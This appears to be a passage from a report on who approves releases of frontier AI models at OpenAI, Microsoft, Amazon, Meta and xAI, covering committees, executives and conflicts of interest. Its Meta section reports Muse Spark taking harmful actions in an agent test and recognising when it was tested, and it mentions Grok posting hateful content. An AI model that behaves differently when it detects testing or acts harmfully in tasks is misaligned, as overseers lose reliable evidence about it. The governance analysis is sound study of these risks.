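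Under the 2025 framework, any of several teams might make the same discovery and could ask for an urgent review, but no particular team is responsible for forecasting the danger and raising the alarm. This may make little difference when a model fails a scheduled test, because the results go to the SAG anyway. It matters more for warning signs that emerge outside those tests, such as a new prompting technique or a worrying trend across several models.

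### What the committee reviews

Before a model is ready, the SAG's members approve the threat models that OpenAI uses to set its thresholds. These threat models describe how a capability could lead to severe harm. When the members later judge a model's safeguards, they take into account the risk that other companies' models already create.

The SAG also makes the "final determination" when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. On 14 April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, telling TechCrunch that it was "not a frontier model". The framework published the next day covers both frontier models and smaller updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability. The SAG could therefore insist on reviewing a model that the product team regarded as routine.

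The committee's judgement still depends on the evidence it receives. In the week before OpenAI published the new framework, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the company's practices were still "really rigorous". The framework relies heavily on automated tests, which OpenAI said it needed to keep up with more frequent releases.

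Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update overall but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". OpenAI had dropped a promise to test versions of its models that were fine-tuned, or trained further, to perform better in dangerous fields such as bioengineering. Under the new framework, testers still use a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests, but fine-tuning appears only as an example of what to do if OpenAI plans to release a model's weights. Testing without fine-tuning is reasonable for a model that outsiders cannot retrain, but a fine-tuned version can reveal abilities that ordinary tests miss, and without one the SAG has less warning of what a later model may do.

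### When management disagrees

If the SAG recommends delaying a release, the framework allows management to reject the advice without answering the SAG's objections in writing. It also does not bar the chief executive, Sam Altman, from delegating the decision to an executive in charge of research or products.

Under OpenAI's rules, staff document the SAG's decision and its reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary, subject to limits on highly sensitive information. An employee who found that management had released a model against the SAG's advice could raise a concern under the company's complaints policy. But rejecting the advice would not itself break the framework, so the employee might have little to complain about. OpenAI also promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but it does not promise to reveal whether the SAG agreed.

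The 2025 framework does not specify when management must tell the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) about a disagreement. Under the 2023 version, the board received each case automatically, which made it much harder for an executive to hide unwelcome advice.

The SSC's briefings and the approval right it gained in October 2025 partly fill this gap for releases. The directors are less likely to learn of a dispute about continuing to train a model, since it might arise months before any release.

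Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) published the harshest assessment, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They classified the framework's clauses by how strongly they push people towards an action, from allowing it to demanding it. They classified some safety tests as requested but none as demanded, because the chief executive controls the SAG's membership and the resources for the work, and can ignore its advice. They wanted the SAG to have stronger guarantees of independence, resources and time.

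The paper is right about the chief executive's powers but overstates its case in two ways. It describes Altman as still helping to lead the SSC, although he had left it a year earlier, which makes the check on him look weaker than it was. It also stresses that the framework was "nothing more than a PDF file". The same could be said of any company policy, and employees and directors can still cite a public rule when a manager ignores it.

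Coggins and colleagues also drew attention to a clause that lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts, find that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it publicly. It must also remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions are sensible, but the clause does not require the SAG's consent, so the executives facing the competition could decide whether it justified weaker safeguards.

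### A chair for one year

The framework does not name the SAG's chair or members. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the group only as "a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders". The public learned Agarwal's name because a spokesperson gave it to Obsolete. Some members probably run the teams that build OpenAI's safeguards and so help judge their own work, but outsiders cannot tell how many.

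Members serve one-year terms, and management can reappoint them. The framework says only that the chair should rotate, but the spokesperson said the leadership also served for a year. OpenAI argued that this would balance "continuity of knowledge and expertise" with "fresh and timely perspectives".

Rotating the committee's chair has some merit. A new chair may question a test that everyone else takes for granted. After a few years, OpenAI would have several senior people who had led a difficult review, so one departure would do less harm. Rotation also makes it harder for a weak chair to stay indefinitely.

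A one-year term gives the chair little time to build the standing needed to contradict a chief executive. She might see only a few major models through the process before returning to an ordinary staff job under the executives whose plans she had criticised. Those executives would also decide whether she got a second term. A fixed term can protect an official if nobody can remove her early, but the framework does not rule out early removal.

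The arrangement improves the committee's expertise more than its independence. OpenAI could have kept most of the benefit of rotation by giving the chair a single longer term and requiring the board's consent to remove her.

### Agarwal's time as chair

Sandhini Agarwal joined OpenAI in January 2020. Her profile on The Org, which may be out of date, lists her as a policy researcher on the Deployment Planning team. She led the analysis of bias in the GPT-3 language model and developed OpenAI's first content filter. Her years of work on how to release models responsibly were good preparation for the committee.

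The spokesperson said she was "functionally heading up all of the governance work", including all the "evaluation calls" about which protections were necessary. This suggests that governance was her main job, and she is not known to have held a product post. It also suggests she had more authority than the framework gave her, since the SAG could only advise.

According to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, Agarwal "previously led AI safety teams" at the company. If she led any of them while chair, she may have been judging safeguards built by people who reported to her. That would be a milder conflict than having a sales target, but it could still have made her too confident in work she knew well.

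Her first term should have ended in about February 2026. OpenAI does not appear to have announced a successor or a second term, and there is no public evidence that the promised rotation took place. Axios did not mention the SAG when it reported that she had left the company in July 2026. If she was still chair then, she had served for about 17 months, roughly twice as long as Candela ran Preparedness. If she had already handed over, the public did not know who was advising on OpenAI's most dangerous models.

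### Ten months without a head

OpenAI left the post empty when it had reason to expect preparedness to become harder. In its April framework, it wrote that its systems would soon be able to create "meaningful risk of severe harm" and that safeguarding them would take "a new level of planning and coordination across the company". Dividing the work among several teams put specialists closer to the systems they were testing or protecting, but left nobody whose sole job was to coordinate that work.

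The advertisement for a new head suggests that OpenAI came to see this as a problem. A copy of OpenAI's *Head of Preparedness* (2025) on a jobs site is dated 18 December, nine days before Altman promoted the vacancy on X. OpenAI wanted a "directly responsible leader" to build and coordinate tests, threat models and safeguards. It had divided much of this work among teams in the spring. Altman warned applicants that it would be "a stressful job". Rising risks may also explain the decision to hire. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary* that OpenAI had warned in December that some of its upcoming models could pose a "high" cybersecurity risk.

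The post was in Safety Systems, the department run by Johannes Heidecke, and came with "a small, high-impact team". The advertisement did not name a manager, but the new head would most likely have reported to Heidecke or one of his deputies. OpenAI's *Head of Preparedness*, a fuller copy of the advertisement on an investor's website, does not mention the board or the SAG, and lists "governance" among the groups the new head would work with. The committee apparently still advised on releases.

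The new head would interpret test results and make sure they "directly inform launch decisions". Those results could be evidence for delaying a launch, but the head could not order a delay. The advertisement does not support SiliconANGLE's report that the role also included setting risk thresholds and determining when a model needed restrictions.

The same person would also oversee the tests and the design of the safeguards, a conflict Lilian Weng had in 2024. The committee improves on relying on one person because its members can review the evidence without having built the safeguards. But this works only if they come from other teams, and OpenAI has not published their names.

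The salary was high enough to attract people with good jobs elsewhere, but the package also tied the new head to OpenAI's commercial success. It included equity, and OpenAI reserved the right to change pay at any time because of "individual performance, team or company results, or market conditions". Such terms are common in American employment, but here they meant that executives could cut the pay of someone whose warnings had delayed a profitable launch. OpenAI filled the vacancy in early 2026.

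## Who decides at Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft and Amazon published their safety frameworks in February 2025, the deadline that companies had accepted at the Seoul summit. Both frameworks leave the final decision on a dangerous model to senior executives, identified by rank, not by name. At Microsoft, the "Executive Officers" responsible for AI governance decide, or delegate the decision. At Amazon, "senior leadership" decides, which appears to include the head of the unit that builds the models. Rohit Prasad ran that unit until December 2025, when Amazon gave it to Peter DeSantis.

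Microsoft also helped judge OpenAI's models through a joint Deployment Safety Board. In 2022, Microsoft probably tested GPT-4 on users in India without the board's approval.

| Office in the framework | Part in the decision | Likely holder | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: Executive Officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Make the final decision | Brad Smith, possibly with Kevin Scott | Inferred from a council they chaired in 2023 |
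| Microsoft: Chief Responsible AI Officer | Reviews changes to the framework | Natasha Crampton (2025) | Her company title |
| Amazon: senior vice president for the model development team | Receives reports of dangerous results and probably shares in the decision | Rohit Prasad, then Peter DeSantis from December 2025 | Inferred from the organisation chart |
| Amazon: Chief Security Officer | Same | Steve Schmidt (2025) | His company title |
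| Amazon: legal counsel | Same | Unclear | The term could fit many people |

### Microsoft's approval clause

Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), staff first screen a model with benchmarks for general abilities such as reasoning, planning and software engineering, at several points from early training to just before release. If the model performs at the frontier, testers look directly for dangerous abilities and rate each one low, medium, high or critical. For example, a "high" rating for cyberattacks means that the model could help someone of modest skill disrupt critical infrastructure.

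Microsoft can release a model under its ordinary AI rules if the model is rated low or medium. If the model is rated high or critical, staff must add safeguards and test again until the rating falls to medium or below. They then send the results, with a recommendation, to the "Executive Officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance program (or their delegates)", who make the final decision.

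The recommendation must show that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The limit on ratings still applies, so the officers cannot use those benefits to excuse a "high" rating. They must also judge whether staff made "a good faith attempt" to discover everything the model could do, which makes them responsible for the quality of the evidence as well as the conclusion. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it cannot reduce a risk enough.

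The officers have less guidance on two of the dangers, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Microsoft added both to its list in February 2026, but it was still working out how to test for them and how much risk to accept. An officer deciding on a model that seemed able to evade human control would have no agreed threshold to apply.

Microsoft sets no limits on who can be a delegate, so the delegate could come from the division that built the model. Some delegation is reasonable, since a top executive at a company of Microsoft's size cannot study every test result. But in the same framework, Microsoft requires the internal experts who decide whether to bring in outside testers to be independent of the model's development team. It could easily have applied the same rule to the person who approves the release.

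The framework falls under Microsoft's "independent internal audit and board oversight", so the auditors and the board can check the officers' work. Employees can also report concerns anonymously. However, Microsoft does not require the directors to see any particular decision, before or after a release. An auditor could confirm that the right person signed the recommendation, but might not have the technical knowledge to tell whether that person should have refused to sign.

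The approval clause, including its reference to delegates, has the same wording in Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) and the 2026 revision. The revision followed new laws in California and New York and a European code of practice. Microsoft now has to discuss improvements to the framework at least every twelve months, instead of every six as it had promised before. It also promises to publish material changes within 30 days of adopting them.

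### Who the executive officers probably are

The best clue to the officers' identity is Microsoft's October 2023 description of its Responsible AI Council, which brought senior people together to "confront difficult questions". Brad Smith, the company's vice chair and president, and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer and executive vice president of AI, chaired the council. If Microsoft kept that structure, Smith is very probably one of the executive officers, and Scott may be another. This inference relies on a document sixteen months older than the approval clause, and Microsoft could have changed the council since.

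Smith and Scott had different interests in a launch. Smith is responsible for legal and public affairs, so a harmful release would cause him much more trouble than a late one. Scott's title in 2023 put him in charge of AI technology, so a delay could have set back his own plans. If they shared the decision, Smith's interests would partly offset Scott's, but the framework has no rule on whether all the officers must agree.

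Of the three other executives often mentioned in accounts of AI safety at Microsoft, only Natasha Crampton has a formal role under the framework. As Chief Responsible AI Officer, she reviews changes to the framework before Microsoft adopts them. This gives her some influence over the rules, though "reviewed" may mean less than "approved", and she has no vote on individual models.

Crampton's Office of Responsible AI has more power over how people use models. According to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a submission to the OECD, the office defines restricted uses, and teams must notify it of sensitive ones. An executive officer looking for a delegate might well choose Crampton, who knows the rules and does not run a product, but public sources don't show whether any officer has done so.

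Sarah Bird, the chief product officer for responsible AI, works closer to the products. Her job suggests that she would help produce the safeguards and test results behind a recommendation and that someone else would accept or reject it. If she were also a delegate, she could be judging her own teams' work.

Mustafa Suleyman joined in March 2024 to run Microsoft AI, the division that makes the Copilot assistant and has since begun training its own models. He has the most obvious commercial interest of the three, because his division's results depend on those models. The framework does not give him a vote, but it does not prevent an executive officer from delegating the decision to him. He would then be approving his own division's model. There is no evidence that this has happened.

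### The board Microsoft shared with OpenAI

For years the most capable models in Microsoft's products came from OpenAI, so the important decisions involved both companies. In 2021 they set up the process for a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft described it in the same paper, written for the British government's AI summit and dated 26 October 2023 in AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)*.

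The companies agreed on capability thresholds. When a model reached one, the board had to review it before its first release or before either company put it into a product. Staff prepared files on the risks they had found, how they had measured and addressed them, and any outside tests or attempts to make the model misbehave. Microsoft then separately reviewed the finished product and could add protections such as content filters. Microsoft wrote that the two companies had used the joint process for several models, including GPT-4.

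Microsoft did not list the members in its account of the joint board. It described the board's work as a "review" but did not say whether members could reject a model or what happened if the two companies disagreed. People who later discussed the board, including a Microsoft spokesman, referred to its "approval", so it probably had some power to reject models. But each company had a commercial reason to approve them. OpenAI wanted to show what its models could do and Microsoft wanted to put them in its search engine, so no member's employer would gain from a delay.

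### The GPT-4 test in India

Fortune (2023) reported that people in India began encountering a strange new chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine in late 2022, months before the chatbot, which called itself Sydney, became notorious for telling a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Fortune did not identify the model behind the Indian version.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, made the accusation in a June 2024 New York Times story that the NZ Herald carried. He said some OpenAI employees believed the Indian test used a version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He had been told that Microsoft ran the test without the safety board's approval. The board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving oddly, and Kokotajlo said it then did nothing to stop a wider launch.

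Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, disputed this when the story appeared. He said the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved it. His mention of a predecessor is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's own paper, which dates the joint board's process to 2021, though the board may have had another name at first. In either case, the companies had a joint review by the time of the tests.

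Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, but later reporting supports it. Windows Central, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the Journal's Keach Hagey, gives the same account. The two articles probably draw on the same reporting, so they should count as one source, but it is a better source than Kokotajlo alone because Hagey based the excerpt on insiders' accounts. Microsoft most likely ran the test without approval.

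OpenAI's directors were also poorly informed. One independent director learned of the test from an employee after a board meeting that Sam Altman had attended. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, then a director, later found that it had approved only one.

In both cases, OpenAI's directors learned of the joint board's decisions through Altman, if at all. A regular written report from the joint board to the directors would have exposed the false claim about the enhancements and might have revealed the test in India much sooner. The test also showed that Microsoft, because it controlled Bing, could release a model to users before the joint board had approved it, and that the joint board would not know unless someone told it.

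### The board's later role

By 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI could each follow their published procedures without the other's involvement. OpenAI's decisions went through its own advisers, management and directors. Microsoft's 2026 framework does not mention the joint board and mainly covers models Microsoft builds itself. It also applies to another company's model if Microsoft retrains it using more than a third as much computing power as the original training took.

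Microsoft still reviewed OpenAI's models before selling them. According to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), the review covered every flagship model added to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which business customers use OpenAI's models, and every release of Phi, Microsoft's own family of small models. This review may have replaced some of the joint board's work, but it lets Microsoft decide only what Microsoft sells, not what OpenAI releases through ChatGPT.

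These documents do not show whether the companies abolished the joint board or kept it under their private contract. Joint review became more awkward once Microsoft was training rival models, because its staff would see a competitor's unreleased work. If the board has ended, OpenAI's releases are no longer reviewed by a group that includes people who don't work for Altman. That loss is probably small, though, given how the board handled the Indian test.

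### Amazon's approval clause

Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework sets one threshold for each of three dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and AI that could fully automate AI research. A model reaches the cyberattack threshold if it helps a moderately skilled person find valuable new software flaws and automate attacks on them.

If a test result exceeds a threshold, the testers must report it to "Amazon senior leadership". The report goes to the Chief Security Officer, legal counsel and the senior vice president "for the model development team". The development team adds safeguards, and staff test whether they work. Senior leadership then approves the safeguards and reviews the new results as part of a "go/no-go decision" on release.

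The three people who receive the report are probably also the senior leaders who decide. Amazon doesn't state this explicitly, and "senior leadership" could include others, such as the chief executive, Andy Jassy. The framework has no rule for disagreements. If the security chief thought a safeguard was inadequate and the senior vice president disagreed, Amazon might still release the model, or the dispute might go to Jassy.

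Amazon does not provide for delegates, which should make it harder to pass the decision down to a junior manager. But it also gives the board no role in the process and does not provide for internal audit. Its company-wide Responsible AI Governance Program gets "visibility" into whether teams follow the framework, which is useful for catching a skipped test but does not let the program reverse a decision.

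The procedure also begins late, because Amazon promises not to release a dangerous model to the public without safeguards but does not promise to stop developing one or to keep its own staff from using it. In 2025 Amazon tested its Nova Premier model for all three dangers and judged it safe to release. This tested the evaluations more than the executives, who face a difficult decision only when a model crosses a threshold.

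### From Prasad to DeSantis

Amazon does not name the senior vice president in the framework, but in 2025 only Prasad fitted the description. Previously head scientist for the Alexa voice assistant, he had led the company's AGI organisation, which builds the Nova models, since 2023. GeekWire gives his rank as senior vice president. He therefore very probably held the safety role from the framework's publication in February 2025, although Amazon is not known to have announced it.

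Jassy told employees on 17 December 2025 that Prasad would leave at the end of the year (Nusca, 2025, *Amazon shakes up its AI leadership*). In the memo, which Amazon published, Jassy wrote that Prasad had decided to leave and gave no sign of a dispute. DeSantis, who had worked at Amazon for more than 27 years and helped build its cloud business, would run a new organisation combining the Nova models with chips and quantum computing, and would report directly to Jassy.

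The memo does not mention the safety framework or who would receive its reports. DeSantis is the most likely successor because he took over the whole model organisation and was already a senior vice president. The other candidate is Pieter Abbeel, an AI researcher who took charge of the team that builds the base model. His team fits the phrase "model development team" more closely, but he works under DeSantis. If Amazon applied the clause to Abbeel, the approver would be even more directly involved in building the model.

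DeSantis came to the role with a different background. He had been responsible for data centres and cloud services on which millions of customers depend, so he knows how serious the failure of a large system can be. But his experience is in infrastructure, and he would probably rely on Abbeel, whose own team had built the model, to tell him whether a test had revealed everything the model could do.

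### When the builder is also an approver

Including the head of the model unit has the usual advantages of involving a senior insider, and that executive cannot later claim ignorance of the danger. Amazon's framework also makes the development team responsible for the safeguards, so the team's head has to see the report. None of these reasons requires giving the executive a vote on release. In its governance section, Amazon gives no reason for the arrangement.

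DeSantis has a larger conflict of interest than Prasad had, because he runs the chip business as well as the models. Jassy wrote of the advantages of "optimizing across models, chips, and cloud software and infrastructure". If Amazon designs a model partly to show what its Trainium chips can do, delaying the model could also hurt chip sales. In his farewell tribute to Prasad, Jassy credited him with twelve models, good value for money and tens of thousands of business customers, which gives some idea of how Jassy measured success in the job. This is weak evidence, since a farewell message is an unlikely place to praise someone for holding back a release, but an executive reading it would have little doubt that Amazon rewards releasing models and winning customers.

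The security chief and the lawyers are the main check, since neither runs the model business. A security chief can judge cyber threats and the risk of model theft, but may know little about biological weapons. A company lawyer's job is to protect Amazon, which usually means avoiding harm to the public but can also mean avoiding a written record of doubts.

Microsoft's clause is better designed in this respect because it assigns the decision to executives responsible for governance rather than to whoever built the model. Amazon could get much the same protection by sending DeSantis the report and leaving the vote to the others. It would then need to add someone who knows the science well enough to question his team's evidence.

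## Who decides at Meta and xAI

Meta gives the executive in charge of building its models even more power over their release than Amazon does. Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer since June 2025, runs the laboratory that develops the models, approves their release, and supervises the director who assesses their risks. That director was very probably Summer Yue, who came from Wang's previous company.

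xAI, the maker of Grok, makes staff called "risk owners" responsible for reducing particular dangers. Its frameworks do not name these people or give their job titles, and do not specify who approves a release.

| Framework | Who decides or takes responsibility | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, February 2025 | "A leadership team" approves releases | No name in the framework |
| Meta, 2026 | Chief AI Officer approves releases; Director of Alignment and Risk runs the risk assessments | Alexandr Wang; very probably Summer Yue, at least until June 2026 |
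| xAI, February 2025 (draft) | One risk owner each for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control | No name in the framework |
| xAI, August 2025 | Risk owners, with no areas listed | No name in the framework |
| xAI, December 2025 | Risk owners, who also run audits and watch for incidents | No name in the framework |
| xAI, June 2026 | Risk owners, who watch for incidents but no longer run audits | No name in the framework |

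### Meta's leadership team

In its first framework, Meta (2025) wrote that research and product teams, with other specialists as needed, would review the risk left after safeguards. "A leadership team" would then ask for more tests, require better safeguards or approve the release. According to a footnote, "senior-level decision-makers" would approve the final assessment of how much a model could help an attacker. Meta did not define either group, so the same product executives could have sat in both.

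On 30 June 2025, Mark Zuckerberg combined Meta's AI businesses and projects into a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs (Fortune, 2025). He made Alexandr Wang, until then chief executive of the data-labelling company Scale AI, Meta's first chief AI officer.

### Two offices replace the team

The second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, assigns the decisions to the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Suppose tests show that a new model could help a small, unskilled group make a chemical weapon. The two officers study results from a version without safeguards and rate the model "high". Staff then add safeguards and check that these reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". Finally, the Chief AI Officer or the director decides whether to approve the model, ask for more tests or require better safeguards.

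Read alone, that clause lets either officer approve a release, but another section requires the Chief AI Officer's approval for deployment, so the director probably cannot release a model alone. She may not be able to block one either, since Wang could apparently approve a model even if she wanted another month of testing. Her best formal chance to resist comes earlier, when both officers assign the risk rating, because a "high" rating makes safeguards compulsory. But she reports to Wang, and the framework has no rule for resolving a disagreement between them.

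Meta has checks outside the laboratory. Before any launch, a company-wide review must confirm that staff have dealt with the risks, and an internal governance team periodically examines how Meta manages them. The board oversees compliance but has no stated role in decisions about particular models. Meta calls this a "Lines of Defense" model. Banks use such models to separate the people who take risks from those who check them, but at Meta the director who assesses the AI models works for the executive who builds them. The company-wide review could provide that separation, but Meta does not say who runs it or whether it can overrule Wang.

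The procedure Meta is developing for employees to report breaches of the framework has a similar problem. Employees will be able to report anonymously, but all reports will go to the governance team, the director and Wang, the Chief AI Officer, so Wang would receive any complaint about himself. Anthropic addressed the same problem in 2024 by promising that complaints about its Responsible Scaling Officer could go to its board of directors.

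Meta also changed its heading for the most dangerous models from "Stop development" to "Develop with Mitigations". The difference is fairly small despite the softer wording, because both versions allow work on such a model to continue only with adequate safeguards. In the 2026 version, readers can identify the officers who judge the risk.

### Wang and Yue

Wang joined Meta as part of its roughly $15 billion investment in Scale AI, according to Capital Brief's *Meta unveils Muse Spark, first model from Zuckerberg's superintelligence team*. In August 2025 Meta split the new organisation into four teams. Wang took direct charge of TBD Lab, which develops the company's language models, and Rob Fergus led FAIR, the long-standing research group, according to Built In's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs*.

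The organisation spent nine months building its first model, Muse Spark. If Wang had refused to release it, he would have had to tell Zuckerberg that the first product of an expensive reorganisation was not ready. No other executive with a known approval role had such a direct personal stake in one launch.

Under the framework, he must also give the director enough staff, money and computing power for "state-of-the-art" work on risk. He could do that without having the final say on releases.

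Yue left her job as Scale AI's vice president of research in July 2025 to work on alignment and safety with Wang at Meta, according to TBPN Digest's *Meta's Super Intelligence Lab talent surge* (2025). She had earlier spent six years at Google DeepMind. IQ.wiki's *Summer Yue* adds that she had been Scale AI's director of safety and standards. Neither source is strong, but both describe suitable experience for the job.

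The evidence that Yue became Director of Alignment and Risk is indirect. Meta's framework mentions the title without naming who holds it, but the company's safety report on Muse Spark lists her as the contact. 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox* describes the laboratory's "director of safety and alignment", very probably Yue, rushing to stop an AI agent from deleting her email. The incident has little bearing on how well she assesses models, but the article supports the view that the laboratory had one director for this work.

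Yue's history with Wang may have made him more willing to listen to her, but it also made her a weak check on him. She had followed him from one company to another within weeks, and he controlled her budget and supervised her work.

She may have left the post. Meta's April 2026 safety report lists her as the only contact, its June report lists her and Nathaniel Li, and its July report lists only Li. But she may only have stopped handling correspondence about the reports.

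Meta hired more safety specialists in the same period. In June 2026 Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, founders of the AI security startup Virtue AI, joined the laboratory (Axios, *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security*, 2026). Song became vice president of AI research (Hale, *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*, 2026). Their knowledge of attacks on AI agents could improve Meta's tests considerably, but the framework gives a vice president of research no formal role in approving models.

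### What Meta approved in 2026

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, calls the Chief AI Officer and the director the "key decision-makers" on the model's risk ratings. Legal, policy, risk and compliance teams also took part in the review that ended in "sign-off" on those ratings. So people outside the laboratory were involved, but Meta did not specify whether any of them could have refused.

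The officers had to weigh difficult results. Without safeguards, Muse Spark reached the "high" threshold for chemical and biological risks, and Meta concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. For loss of control, Meta rated the model "moderate or lower" even without safeguards. Yet in one test of AI agents' behaviour, Muse Spark took harmful actions 47.7 percent of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 never did. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, also found that Muse Spark recognised when it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had examined. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in actual use.

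Meta's argument for release was reasonable. Meta judged that the model was not capable enough to undermine monitoring, and the chat assistant did not give the model the tools that the more worrying scenarios required. Meta's follow-up found that the model's awareness of being tested had affected its behaviour in three of 20 evaluations, none of which had informed the launch decision. But the argument would have been more convincing from an approver who had not built the model.

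In June, Meta released a version of Muse Spark that reasons for longer. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) still mentions both offices. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), published on 9 July, refers only to "oversight and decision-making processes". The framework had not changed, so Wang very probably still approved the release of 1.1.

Muse Spark 1.1 was safer than its predecessor in some ways, and its rate of harmful actions in the same agent test fell to 1.1 percent. But it solved 92.9 percent of a set of hacking challenges, up from 65.4 percent, and Meta could not rule out a "high" rating for cyberattacks before safeguards. The company also opened the model to outside developers, who could connect it to their own tools. Meta wrote least about who made the decisions for this version, the most capable and most widely available, although it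 had promised that each report would "detail our internal governance processes".

Meta said it published the reports to be transparent, including about "the rationale behind our deployment decisions". It does not explain in the framework's governance sections why the head of model development approves releases.

On 22 November 2026, Wang wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", according to *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026). He urged the industry to depart from its "default path". He has the authority to act on this at Meta, because one danger in the framework is that AI development accelerates until new abilities appear faster than the company can test them. Paul Christiano at OpenAI has also put his worries on record, but he has no models of his own to release.

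### xAI's risk owners

xAI (2025) had a promising idea in its draft of 20 February 2025. "To foster accountability", it would make a risk owner responsible for each of three areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. A specialist with one danger to manage could have fewer conflicts of interest than an executive like Wang, and would find it harder to blame a colleague if a safeguard failed.

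The company gradually made this less specific. In a draft dated 10 February, xAI (2025) promised an updated policy within three months, but the final framework took six. The final version, dated 20 August (xAI, 2025), kept the risk owners but dropped the three areas. In February, xAI wrote that it would "immediately notify" law enforcement of an imminent threat and shut down a system that was making catastrophe materially more likely, but in August it wrote only that it "may" do these things.

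In December, xAI (2025) added periodic audits and incident monitoring to risk owners' duties. Six months later, xAI (2026) removed the audits and mentioned risk owners only in the part of the framework about reporting incidents. It also cut the governance section to two sentences, in which it promises legal and compliance reviews but doesn't identify who carries them out.

None of these versions allows a risk owner to refuse a release. Under the December 2025 framework, for example, Grok had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. If a new version answered one in ten, the risk owner would be responsible for fixing it, and the model would fail xAI's test for release if it was not fixed by the launch date. But the framework allows for cases where the benefits of a release "may outweigh the risks" shown by a benchmark, and it does not specify who makes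 that judgment.

The June 2026 version no longer contains that numerical limit. The final decision now reflects "an overall judgment" of the evidence, so it matters more who makes it. xAI also now promises to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. This is an improvement, since METR's 2025 comparison had found no condition for halting development, but xAI has not assigned anyone to apply the rule.

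Elon Musk, who founded xAI, most likely has the final say in a serious dispute, but this is an inference from his position. SpaceX, which he also runs, owned xAI by June 2026. The framework does not mention SpaceX, so it does not show whether the parent company's executives or directors have any part in approving Grok.

### An outside adviser and a former engineer

Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI from outside the company. The frameworks give an outside adviser no vote and no right to see test results. But his organisation influenced what xAI measured by helping to develop the Virology Capabilities Test, which xAI listed among its benchmarks in 2025. By June 2026, xAI's framework no longer listed any benchmarks, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company still uses that test.

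In these sources, the main public criticism of xAI's safety work by a former employee is a lawsuit. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reported in June that a former engineer, now head of an AI safety think tank, said xAI had fired him for raising concerns. *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, cited TechCrunch in identifying him as Devin Kim and reporting that he had left in September 2025. He sued xAI and SpaceX in a California court days before SpaceX was due to go public.

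According to the complaint, Kim repeatedly told colleagues that xAI was not prioritizing safety when developing Grok, and he worried that the model would incite discrimination and spread information about weapons of mass destruction. The complaint argues that he was right, because Grok posted hateful messages and compared itself to Hitler. Neither company had commented when the Chinese report appeared.

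These are allegations in a lawsuit, and Grok's offensive posts do not show why Kim lost his job. He was an engineer and is not known to have been a risk owner. In August 2025, a month before he left, xAI wrote that employees could report breaches of its framework anonymously, "with protections from retaliation". If Kim's account is accurate, raising concerns was unsafe despite that promise. The June 2026 framework still lists "employee escalation" as a way for risk owners to learn about incidents, but it no longer includes the promise of protection.

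Kim's worry about weapons also fell within one of the three areas in the February 2025 draft. A risk owner with a known title and direct access to the board would have been an obvious person to raise it with. The published frameworks do not show whether xAI ever appointed one.

### A known executive and unknown owners

Meta's arrangement has the more obvious conflict of interest, but outsiders know that Wang both builds and approves the models, and they would notice if he left. At xAI, a risk owner might be a full-time safety specialist or the engineer in charge of training Grok, and all the owners could change without any visible effect on the framework.

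xAI may have good reasons to withhold names. Someone responsible for safeguards against biological weapons could become a target for harassment or for people seeking a way around them. The company does not give this reason, however, and it would not prevent xAI from publishing each owner's job title, other duties and power to delay a release.

Meta has less to disclose, but more of its decision process needs to change. It could let the director, Yue or whoever now holds the post, block a release and take a disagreement to the board, while Wang kept responsibility for the budget. The director could then refuse a model without first persuading the person who built it.

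## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, 2025 to 2026

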